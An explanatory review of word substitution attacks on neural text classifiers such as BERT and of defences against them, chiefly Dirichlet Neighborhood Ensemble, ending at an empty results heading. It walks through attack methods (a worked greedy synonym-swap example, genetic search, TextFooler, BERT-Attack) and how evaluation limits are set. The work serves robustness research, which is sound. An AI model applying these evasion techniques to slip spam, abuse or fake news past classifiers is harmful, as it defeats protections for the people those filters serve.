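# Defending text classifiers against word substitution attacks: Dirichlet neighbourhood ensembles and adversarial training

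## How word substitution attacks work and what a defence can promise

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or sport and business news. Modern classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands of labelled examples. Good ones classify at least nine in ten ordinary texts correctly, but they are easy to mislead deliberately. In a word substitution attack, someone replaces words in a text with similar ones until the classifier's answer changes, although a reader would still give the original answer. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) took a review that complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot", which their classifier marked as negative with 78% confidence. They changed each "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids"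 to "youngsters". The classifier then marked the review as positive with 59.8% confidence.

Word substitution attacks matter most when a writer wants to evade the classifier, as with spam, abuse and fake news. A spelling checker won't catch a synonym. Misspellings can also fool a classifier, but *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) points out that a spelling checker easily detects them.

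### Word vectors, BERT and the test sets

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first turns each word into a word vector (or embedding), a list of perhaps 50 to 300 numbers. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, noted that many language systems of their day treated each word as just a position in a vocabulary, with no notion of similarity between words. With word vectors, words that occur in similar contexts end up close together, so the distance between two vectors, for instance in Stanford's *GloVe* collection, is a rough measure of how similar the words are.

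Distance between word vectors is a very rough guide to whether words are synonyms. "Worst" and "better" appear in similar contexts, and in some sets of word vectors "better" is the nearest neighbour of "worst". Attackers who look up synonyms by distance therefore often use counter-fitted vectors, which researchers have adjusted so that near neighbours are synonyms.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the model that most of the defences below are designed to protect. They pretrained it on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia by hiding words at random and training the network to predict them from the context on both sides. To turn BERT into a classifier, one adds a single output layer and continues training all the parameters on labelled examples. This second stage, called fine-tuning, took at most an hour per task on one Cloud TPU, a specialised Google processor.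 The smaller of the two versions has 110 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

Three datasets recur in research on these attacks. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually known as IMDB, holds 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, with an average length of a little over 200 words. AG News, which *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) assembled from a larger news corpus, has four topics (world, sports, business, science and technology), each with 30,000 training and 1,900 test items of about 44 words. The third dataset, SNLI, is for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected its 570,152 sentence pairs in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. In one pair, the premise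 "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport." The hypotheses average about eight words, so an attacker has few words to substitute.

### A greedy attack, step by step

In a word substitution attack, each word of the text has a synonym set, which contains the word itself and the words allowed to replace it. The attacker searches for a combination of choices from these sets that makes the classifier mislabel the text, usually under a further limit, such as a cap on the share of words changed.

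Take an invented review of twenty words: "A charming film with a clever script and a wonderful cast that kept me smiling from the first scene onwards." Suppose that a classifier gives "positive" a confidence of 0.96, and that the attacker can submit texts and read the confidence but cannot look inside the model. The attacker begins by deleting each word in turn. Without "wonderful" the confidence drops to 0.81, without "charming" to 0.87 and without "clever" to 0.90, while deleting "scene" hardly moves it. With F for the confidence in the right answer and x for the text, the influence of a word w is

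influence(w) = F(x) − F(x without w).

The attacker then works down the ranking, tries every synonym of each word, and keeps the one that leaves the classifier with the lowest confidence in its original answer. The answer flips when that confidence falls below 0.5.

| Word | Confidence in "positive" after each swap | Swap kept |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | superb 0.95, fantastic 0.94, marvellous 0.93, terrific 0.78 | terrific |
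| charming | delightful 0.80, lovely 0.77, endearing 0.71, cute 0.58 | cute |
| clever | smart 0.61, witty 0.60, ingenious 0.55, crafty 0.41 | crafty |

At 0.41 the classifier labels the review "negative" and the attack stops. The review now praises "a cute film with a crafty script and a terrific cast", which a reader would still recognise as positive. The search took 33 queries: one for the original text, twenty for the deletions and twelve for the swaps.

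Such a search is greedy: it takes the best immediate step and never goes back. Much of its effectiveness comes from how it ranks the words. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked BERT on AG News and cut its accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. When they changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 80.8%. Testing a classifier with random synonym swaps will therefore greatly overestimate its robustness.

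### Measuring the damage

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared defences on four measures that later sections also use. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a specific attack has tried to change the answer. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack changes the answer. The fourth measure is the average number of queries the attack makes to the model per text, since a model that takes more queries to fool is harder to attack in practice. Against the attack devised by Jin and colleagues, an undefended BERT on AG News had 94.5% clean accuracy and 19.1% accuracy under attack, with a 79.6% attack success rate and 317 queries per text.

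An attack's success rate can make a bad model look robust, because attackers skip the texts that the model already gets wrong. If one classifier's accuracy falls from 94% to 47% under attack and another's falls from 70% to 42%, the attack succeeds 50% of the time against the first and 40% against the second. Yet the second is less accurate both on clean text and under attack.

Accuracy under attack means little unless the attacker's limits are known. The same attack on the same kind of model left accuracy at 19.1% here and at 12.5% in the results Jin and colleagues reported. Part of the gap is presumably because the later test limited the attacker to changing at most 30% of the words and making a fixed number of queries.

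### Five named attacks

The genetic attack (GA), from Alzantot and colleagues, keeps a population of 60 altered copies of the text. It makes new copies by combining words from the most damaging ones, swaps another word in each, and repeats this for up to 20 generations. It fooled a recurrent network on 97% of the IMDB reviews tried, compared with 52% for a greedy version that used the same swaps. Researchers are still developing evolutionary attacks, most recently GAversary in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

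PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) is a greedy attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) first chose the best swap for every word, then ordered the swaps by the drop in confidence each caused, multiplied by a weight for how much the original word matters. On IMDB, the attack cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.5% while replacing under 4% of the words.

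TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, follows the same steps as the worked example but also filters the candidate words. It takes up to 50 candidates for each word from counter-fitted vectors, then drops any that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as scored by a separate sentence-comparison model.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines word substitution with character edits. The attack tries five changes to each important word and keeps the most damaging one: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a lookalike character, or replacing the whole word with a near neighbour. Li, Ji and colleagues reported 100% success on IMDB reviews against the sentiment services that Amazon and Microsoft sold at the time.

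*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) feeds the sentence to a pretrained BERT and takes its top predictions at each position as candidate replacements, so the candidates for a word depend on the sentence around it. This is a problem for any defence that prepares for a fixed list of substitutes. BERT's predictions also mix synonyms with antonyms, so the attack has to filter out the antonyms for sentiment tasks.

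The *BERT-ATTACK* paper also compared three of the five attacks on fine-tuned BERT. On IMDB, GA reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 45.7% with about 6,500 queries per review, TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% with about 1,100, and BERT-Attack reduced it to 11.4% with about 450. GA's weaker result is surprising because it uses a population search, which the benchmark *Searching for an Effective Defender* describes as usually more successful, given enough queries. The candidate lists may explain the result, since GA in its published settings chooses among at most four replacements at a time, while TextFooler chooses among up to 50. The GA figure is also based on only 50 reviews.

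Readers mostly give altered texts the same label as the originals. In the study by Alzantot and colleagues, 92.3% of readers' labels for altered reviews matched the original sentiment. For TextFooler, the agreement was 92% on short film reviews and 85% on SNLI, where some swaps produced sentences such as "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

### What the attacker can observe

GA, PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack are score-based attacks, in which the attacker submits texts and reads the classifier's confidence scores. Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label, so they can still work if a company hides the scores. The method in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) picks 30% of the positions at random and swaps in random synonyms until the label flips. It then restores original words for as long as the label stays wrong, starting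 with those that matter most for similarity to the original text. Finally, a genetic search improves the remaining substitutions.

Gradient-based attacks need access to the model's internals. The attacker uses the gradient to find the direction in which moving each word vector raises the model's error fastest. An attacker can change an image directly in this way, but a shifted word vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by giving every candidate word a fractional weight, adjusting the weights by gradient, and then sampling real words according to the weights.

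Their results show that training a classifier on examples from one attack can protect it mainly against that attack. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, TextFooler succeeded against an ordinary BERT 82.8% of the time and TextGrad 93.5%. Against a BERT whose training included examples generated by TextFooler, TextFooler's success rate fell to 43.6%, but TextGrad still succeeded 81.8% of the time and BERT-Attack 76.4%.

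### Surviving attacks and proving robustness

Even a short text can have too many variants to check them all. A sentence of twenty words with five options for each, including the original, has 5 to the power 20, or 95,367,431,640,625, variants. A classifier that handles a thousand texts a second would need about 3,000 years to check them. For a 208-word review with five options per word, the number of variants has 146 digits.

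The simplest defence is to generate some successful attacks, label them correctly and add them to the training data. It fails because of the same arithmetic. Alzantot and colleagues tried it with 1,000 altered reviews, and the retrained model classified nearly all of them correctly but was no harder to attack on new ones. Jin and colleagues did slightly better, raising BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%, and Ren and colleagues also reported some gain. In *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) instead trained on whole regions of the space of word vectors, each spanned by a word and its synonyms.

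Defences can be empirical or certified, however they train the model. An empirical defence has withstood the attacks tried against it, while a certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given text, no allowed substitution can change the model's correct prediction. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) specifies that the prediction must stay the same under any allowed change. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) meets this requirement by computing an upper bound on the model's loss (its training error score) over all variants of the text at once, instead of checking each one. If the bound is low enough, no variant can change the prediction.

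A paper's wording can make an empirical defence sound like a certified one. Zhou and colleagues write that their training can "guarantee with high probability" robustness throughout a region, but they also grant that their method provides no certified lower bound, so it is an empirical defence.

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which such a proof exists. Provided that the test texts and the allowed substitutions are the same, the measures fall in a fixed order:

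certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best possible attack ≤ accuracy under any attack actually run.

Nobody can compute a model's true robustness exactly for long texts. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 texts correctly, an attack breaks 30 of them, and a proof covers 45. True robustness then lies between 45 and 60 texts, and the remaining 15 are undecided. The attack may have missed a substitution that works, or the proof method may be too crude to certify a text that is safe. Researchers can narrow the range with stronger attacks, which lower the upper bound, or tighter proofs, which raise the lower bound.

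A proof also covers only the substitutions it allows for. Li, Xu and colleagues surveyed certified defences for their benchmark and found that all but one assumed the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use.

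## Choosing which word swaps to defend against

Before training, the builder of a defence has to decide which word swaps the model should withstand. Every later result depends on this choice because it determines what the model trains on, what a proof covers and which swaps the test attack can make. Attackers will use words outside the synonym sets if the sets are too small, but sets that are too large will include words that change the meaning. A model that learns to treat "riveting" and "baffling" alike, for example, will get worse at telling good reviews from bad ones.

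### Where synonym sets come from

The simplest way to build a synonym set is to take a word's nearest neighbours among ordinary GloVe vectors, but these often include antonyms. Counter-fitted vectors largely remove the antonyms, but most of the remaining neighbours aren't synonyms either. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took the words that TextFooler had changed in AG News items, collected 30 candidates for each word by three methods, and sorted the candidates using WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind.

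| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the same word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Some words in the last column may be acceptable replacements that WordNet doesn't list, and no reader checked them, so the figures in the first column are probably too low. Even if they were ten times higher, fewer than one in ten candidates would be synonyms in the right sense.

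Taking synonyms from WordNet causes a different problem, because many words have several senses. In a review that says "I highly recommend it", "recommend" can become "commend". WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate", which fit only when "recommend" means to push for something. PWWS pools the synonyms of all senses. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in AG News items and found that about 20% matched the sense in the text and 75% belonged to another sense. They suggest identifying the word's sense first and using only the synonyms for that sense.

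A masked language model such as BERT suggests words that fit the sentence but can change its meaning. For example, "great" and "awful" both fit "The film was ...". *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that uses such suggestions and also deletes words. Human judges found that only 7% of the altered texts they checked kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. According to *SLAM* (2026), which tests watermarks in generated text against word swaps, random WordNet swaps tend to introduce awkward, rare words, while BERT's are fluent but vaguer than the original. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, takes its candidates from counter-fitted vectors and uses BERT only for words that have no such vector.

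Small differences in meaning can also add up along a chain of neighbours. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* gives each word at most eight counter-fitted neighbours within a set distance. If a model treated neighbours as the same word, and their neighbours too, 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words would merge into a single group containing "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The original genetic attack could move along such chains by swapping the same word repeatedly. The paper's version requires every replacement to be a neighbour of the original word, and excludes swaps that make the text much less probable according to a language model. Even so, the median IMDB review has 10^31 variants.

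### Four limits on the attacker

A test also has to set how many candidates the attacker may try per word, what share of the words may change, how similar the whole text must stay, and how many queries the attacker may make. Li and colleagues set some of these limits by running five greedy attacks on an undefended BERT and varying one limit at a time. On AG News, accuracy under attack fell as the number of candidates rose but barely changed beyond 50, so they allowed 50. In the same way, they capped the share of changed words at 30% on AG News and 10% on IMDB, or about 13 and 21 words in a text of average length.

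These experiments show when a wider choice of substitutes stops helping the attacker, but readers may stop accepting the altered text at a different point. Li and colleagues note that longer candidate lists produce worse texts.

The share of words changed has a very large effect. Hou and colleagues attacked an undefended BERT on the film-review sentences of SST-2 with different budgets and measured the attack success rate:

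| Share of words the attacker may change | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.56% | 19.40% | 31.56% |
| 10% | 42.69% | 43.99% | 56.78% |
| 15% | 62.79% | 72.35% | 77.73% |
| 20% | 75.41% | 84.85% | 88.74% |
| 25% | 82.84% | 86.44% | 93.51% |
| 30% | 86.67% | 92.03% | 95.81% |

An attack limited to changing 5% of the words can swap one word in a twenty-word sentence, while a 25% limit allows five swaps. At 5%, a BERT with no defence resists 85% of TextFooler's attacks, so a high figure at that limit doesn't show that a defence works. The stated share can also overstate how many words change. In the WordNet test in *SLAM*, each word had a 30% chance of replacement, but words without a synonym stayed as they were, so the real share was well below 30%.

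The similarity limit is meant to preserve the meaning of the whole text. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts the original and altered texts into vectors, and the attacker may keep a change only if the two vectors are close enough. Li and colleagues required a score of 0.84, following Jin and colleagues. Thresholds can be compared only if they use the same scale. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that TextFooler's official threshold of 0.841 is based on the angle between the vectors. It corresponds to 0.878 in cosine similarity, the more common measure, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. BERT-Attack requires a cosine similarity of only 0.2.

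In TextFooler's standard implementation, the similarity limit does very little. The attack compares each new version of the text with the previous version, not with the original, so many small changes can add up to a large one. On AG News, Hauser and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 88.8% without the limit and 85.0% with it. When they compared every version with the original, the rate fell to about 25%. On Yelp reviews, the same correction reduced it from 90.5% to 49.2%.

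Even with the right comparison, the encoder misses many bad swaps. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per text with random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms.

The last limit is on queries, which Li and colleagues capped at the number of candidates times the length of the text, or about 2,200 for an average AG News item. The cap leaves enough queries for a greedy attack, which tries each candidate at most once, but it handicaps population searches such as genetic search. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) compared genetic and greedy search on short film reviews under TextFooler's other limits. Genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and greedy search 91.1%, but genetic search needed 3,226 queries per text and greedy search 77. GA's weaker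 results in earlier comparisons therefore probably reflect its stricter choice of candidates. A defence that holds up under the query cap may still fail against an attacker who can make more queries.

### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

The papers that introduced these attacks mostly reported that readers gave altered texts the original label. Morris and colleagues instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

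Readers are more lenient about a few changes in a long text. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people labelled altered IMDB reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. But people in the same study rated the similarity of two identical IMDB reviews at 4.13 out of 5 on average, so they can't have been comparing the texts very closely.

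Hauser and colleagues avoided this problem by highlighting each changed word in a short stretch of text. On a seven-point scale, only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved). The figure was 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, another attack that takes its candidates from BERT. The researchers then estimated how many successful attacks consisted entirely of acceptable swaps. If a share q of swaps is acceptable, and each swap is independent of the others, a text with i swaps passes with probability

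q × q × ... × q (i times) = qⁱ.

With q = 0.24, 24% of texts with one swap would pass, but only 1.4% of texts with three. Averaged over the numbers of swaps the attacks made, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks passed and about 1% of BAE's.

The independence assumption could make these estimates too low, because if bad swaps cluster in certain texts, more texts will have none. Hauser and colleagues instead expect the estimates to be too high, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one separately.

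For a classifier, it matters more whether readers would still choose the same label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested this with 378 people in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, using film and service reviews of up to 50 words and nine attacks. Participants labelled 88.8% of the original texts correctly and 71.9% of the altered ones. Accuracy was 85.9% for TextFooler, 74.8% for PWWS, 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for BAE, which is barely better than guessing between two labels.

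TextFooler often damages the meaning of a review but usually leaves its sentiment recognisable, so most of its examples are fair tests of a sentiment classifier. BAE's examples often aren't, because human readers may also think the sentiment has changed. Training a classifier to keep the original label when the sentiment has changed would teach it to make mistakes.

If people will see the text, it also has to look natural. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Changing more words made texts more suspicious and less clear, but the study found no effect on how often people chose the right label. Capping the share of words changed helps to keep texts natural, but it doesn't ensure that the label still applies. How much naturalness matters depends on the attacker's purpose. For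 example, Morris and colleagues describe an illegally distributed PDF whose readers know it has been altered and don't mind as long as they can understand it.

Morris and colleagues also looked for limits that readers would accept. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.90 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings for preserved meaning rose to about 4. These changes cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI. The word-level threshold had the largest effect. On IMDB, removing it raised the success rate to 87.1%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to only 45.0% and removing the grammar checker to 15.0%.

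Even these strict limits let many bad swaps through. Chiang and Lee observed that the modified attack often just changed a verb to an ungrammatical form. Different forms of one word tend to have closer vectors than true synonyms do, so a higher threshold favours them. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct sentences, the grammar checker meant to catch such errors reported only 0.97 per sentence.

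Researchers now also use language models to judge whether edits preserve meaning. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B compare texts before and after automatic edits, and word-level edits had a same-meaning rate of 0.74. These edits include typos and dropped words as well as synonyms, and they weren't selected to mislead a classifier, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often attacks preserve meaning.

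### Ball, box and hull

Once the synonym sets are fixed, many defences replace each set with a continuous region around the word's vector, such as a ball, a box or a convex hull. Training can then use gradients to search the region for the most damaging point, which it can't do directly on a list of separate words.

A ball contains every point within a fixed distance of the original word's vector. A box takes the lowest and highest value that any word in the set has in each coordinate, and contains everything between them. A convex hull contains all weighted averages of the vectors in the set, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. For vectors v₁ to vₙ, these are the points

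a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + ... + aₙvₙ, where every aᵢ ≥ 0 and a₁ + a₂ + ... + aₙ = 1.

Suppose word vectors had only two coordinates, with "film" at (0, 0), "movie" at (3, 1) and "picture" at (4, 4). The hull is the triangle between the three words, with an area of 4. The box is a square with an area of 16, and it includes the corner (0, 4), which is at least 4 units from every word. A ball around "film" with a radius of 3.2 includes "movie" but does not include "picture", although its area is already 32. Including "picture" requires a radius of about 5.7 and an area of about 102. The ball then also includes (−4, −4), which is in the opposite direction from "picture".

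With real word vectors the differences are much greater. The hull of nine vectors has at most eight dimensions, even if each vector has 300 coordinates, while the box usually extends in all 300. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, argue for the hull because it is the smallest convex region that contains every allowed word. They tested defences based on the three shapes on IMDB, and the table shows accuracy under the GA and PWWS attacks.

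| Region used in training | Recurrent network, GA | Recurrent network, PWWS | Convolutional network, GA | Convolutional network, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| Ball | 20.1% | 11.7% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Box | 64.7% | 59.6% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Hull | 79.0% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

These defences differ in more than shape. The box belongs to a method that trains for provable robustness, and its simple form makes the proof practical because a program can pass the lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. Dong and colleagues instead trained on damaging points inside the hull and gave no such proof. The ball's weak results come from small networks and may not apply to BERT. Li and colleagues got much better results on BERT by searching a larger ball.

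The hull also contains points that match no real word, such as the midpoint between "film" and "picture", so training may defend against inputs that no attacker can produce. Neither the hull nor the box corrects errors in the synonym list. If "better" is in the synonym set of "worst", both shapes include it, along with everything on the line between the two words. If a real synonym is missing, it may lie outside both, and a defence can lose much of its accuracy when the attacker uses a different list. A ball needs no list, but it extends equally in every direction, so it can't include a distant synonym without also including any antonym that lies closer.

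## Training and running a Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) trains a classifier on random blends of each word with its synonyms. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, June 2020) first described it. Zhou and colleagues published a revised version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2021. The method is the same in both versions, but some settings and many results differ.

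DNE trains on points in a convex hull of word vectors. Each point is a weighted average of those vectors, so the method can pick points by choosing weights, without computing the hull's boundary. It draws the weights at random, shifts them towards values that make the classifier fail, and trains the classifier on the resulting inputs. To classify a new text, it draws random weights several times and combines the predictions.

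### Virtual sentences

Each word starts with a synonym set. Zhou and colleagues used the lists from the genetic attack (GA), which contain a word's eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors. For a set of m words with vectors x₁ to xₘ, DNE computes

v = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ... + βₘxₘ, with (β₁, ..., βₘ) drawn from Dirichlet(α₁, ..., αₘ).

The Dirichlet distribution produces lists of non-negative weights that sum to one, so v always lies in the hull. Suppose a word has the vector (1, 0) and its two synonyms have (0.6, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.5). If the draw gives the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blended vector is

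0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.2 × (1.2, 0.5) = (0.92, 0.22).

DNE does this separately for every word in a training text. The result is a virtual sentence, a list of blended vectors that the network can process even though it matches no actual text. The virtual sentence keeps the original's label because Zhou and colleagues assume that no point in the hull changes the meaning.

The numbers α₁ to αₘ control the blending. On average, a word's weight is its own α divided by the sum of all the αs. The size of the αs determines how evenly a single draw spreads the weight. If all nine words in a set have an α of 1, every possible blend is equally likely, and the largest of the nine weights averages only 0.31. If they all have an α of 0.1, the largest weight averages at least 0.58, so one word usually dominates. As α approaches zero, each draw approaches a single word's vector, and as α grows,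 every draw approaches the plain average of all the vectors. Small values produce blends close to real word swaps, while larger ones produce more points between the word vectors.

### Why the training region includes synonyms of synonyms

DNE also blends words at prediction time, when the input may already contain an attacker's replacement. Suppose an attacker changes "clever" to "crafty". The classifier doesn't have access to the original word, so it blends "crafty" with its synonyms, perhaps "sly" and "cunning". If neither is in the synonym set of "clever", training on that set alone doesn't prepare the classifier for these blends.

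Zhou and colleagues therefore train on a wider hull that spans the word, its synonyms and the synonyms of those synonyms. The ordinary hull around "crafty" then lies entirely inside the wider hull around "clever". At prediction time, DNE uses only the ordinary hull around each input word.

Dong and colleagues favour the smallest region that contains every allowed substitute, arguing that a looser one exposes the model to needlessly complicated changes that hinder learning. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022), which uses both their method and DNE as baselines, also describes the wider hull as a distinguishing feature of DNE. Preferring the smallest region is compatible with using DNE's wider hull if the region has to cover everything the classifier will process, which includes synonyms of synonyms when there is blending at prediction time.

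Widening the neighbourhood brings in words whose meaning has drifted. Long chains of neighbours can connect "good" to "bad", and although two steps don't drift that far, they drift further than one. Zhou and colleagues reduce the influence of the more distant words by giving them an α of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the word and its direct synonyms.

This halves the average weight of each distant word, but there are usually many more distant words than close ones. With a synonym set of 5 words and 20 further words at the second step, the αs of the close words sum to 5 × 1.0 = 5 and those of the distant words to 20 × 0.5 = 10. On average, two-thirds of the blend comes from words that are not direct synonyms of the original, and one-fifteenth comes from the original word. For a full set of nine words with 50 more at the second step, the distant words' share would be 74% and the original word's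 3%.

### What the classifier learns from a virtual sentence

The aim of training is to make the classifier label random virtual sentences correctly as often as possible. A network can't learn from that goal directly, since an answer is either right or wrong and small changes to the parameters usually leave it the same. Zhou and colleagues instead use the probability that the network assigns to the right label y,

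p(x̃, y) = exp(s_y) / (sum of exp(s_c) over all classes c),

where x̃ is the virtual sentence and s_c is the network's raw score for class c. This formula, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log E[p(x̃, y)] ≥ E[log p(x̃, y)],

where E is the average over random virtual sentences. Raising the right-hand side pushes up a lower limit on the left-hand side. The right-hand side is also just the standard training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, with its sign reversed. DNE therefore needs no special loss function and works with any network that takes word vectors as input.

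The inequality also means that rare failures count for more. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on one virtual sentence and 0.1 on another, the logarithm of the average is −0.69, while the average of the logarithms is −1.20. The second is lower because the logarithm penalises the bad case heavily.

### Three steps towards a harder blend

Random draws rarely find the blends that are hardest for the classifier, so DNE also searches for them using gradients. It takes the logarithm of each weight, η = log β, adjusts the logarithms without constraint, and applies the softmax to turn them back into weights. Adjusting the weights directly could make them negative or stop them summing to one, but the softmax always gives valid weights, so the blend stays inside the hull.

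The update rule in both versions of the paper contains a misprint. It reads

η ← η − ε ‖∂ log p(x̃, y) / ∂η‖₂,

where ε is the step size and the double bars stand for the length of the gradient. A length is a single number, so the rule subtracts the same amount from every logarithm. The softmax cancels any such change, and the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would come out as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again. The intended rule is presumably

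η ← η − ε g / ‖g‖₂, with g = ∂ log p(x̃, y) / ∂η,

which moves the logarithms in the direction that lowers the probability of the right label fastest. Li and colleagues, three of whom also worked on DNE, divide the gradient by its length in this way when they write out the search step of another defence.

The three-word example shows how the corrected rule works. Suppose more weight on the first word would make the classifier more confident in the right label, more weight on the third would make it less confident by the same amount, and the second has no effect. The gradient divided by its length is then about (0.71, 0, −0.71). A step of size 1 roughly halves the first weight and doubles the third, and after the softmax the weights are 0.259, 0.315 and 0.426. The blended vector moves from (0.92, 0.22) to (0.96, 0.34), towards the third word.

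Zhou and colleagues take three steps of size 10, which they describe as small. Whether the steps are small depends on whether the method scales the gradient of each word separately or the gradient of the whole text at once. The formula doesn't specify which, so anyone who reimplements DNE from the paper has to settle this. If the method scales each word's gradient separately, one step of size 10 in the example puts 99.9% of the weight on the third word, so the search jumps almost directly to a real substitution. If it scales the whole text's gradient at once, the step is spread across all the words, and in a 200-word review each word's logarithms move by about 0.7 on average.

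DNE trains on the virtual sentence from every step of the search, not just the last. This exposes the classifier to more of the region, but each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes several times as long as usual.

Training also changes the word vectors. Because v is a weighted sum, training corrects each vector in the blend in proportion to its weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three vectors move in the same direction by 50%, 30% and 20% of the full correction. Over many draws, a word and its synonyms shift together. Ordinary adversarial training moves only the vector of the word it has swapped in, which distorts the positions of the synonyms relative to each other. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this is why the certified defences of the time kept word vectors fixed, even though fixed vectors can't adapt to the task.

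### Combining sixteen predictions

To classify a text, DNE draws 16 sets of random weights, runs the 16 resulting virtual sentences through the network, and averages the class probabilities. More confident predictions count for more. If y is the most probable class for one virtual sentence, the prediction for that sentence has the weight

w = sum over all other classes c of (p(y) − p(c))³.

This weighting comes from image recognition. In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) classified a suspicious image by finding its 50 nearest neighbours in a database and combining the network's predictions for them. Some neighbours were irrelevant, and the network's predictions for these had low confidence, so they gave less weight to low-confidence predictions. With a database of one billion images, this weighting gave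 46.2% accuracy on attacked images, compared with 41.5% for a plain average.

Cubing the gap between the two class probabilities greatly reduces the weight of uncertain predictions. In a two-class problem, a virtual sentence classified as positive with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.8³ = 0.512, while one classified as negative with a probability of 0.55 has a weight of 0.1³ = 0.001. A single confident error can therefore decide the answer. If one of the 16 virtual sentences gets the first prediction and the other 15 get the second, the weighted average gives "positive" a probability of 0.89. A plain average would give it 0.48, and a majority vote would choose "negative" by 15 to 1.

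### Results on reviews, news and sentence pairs

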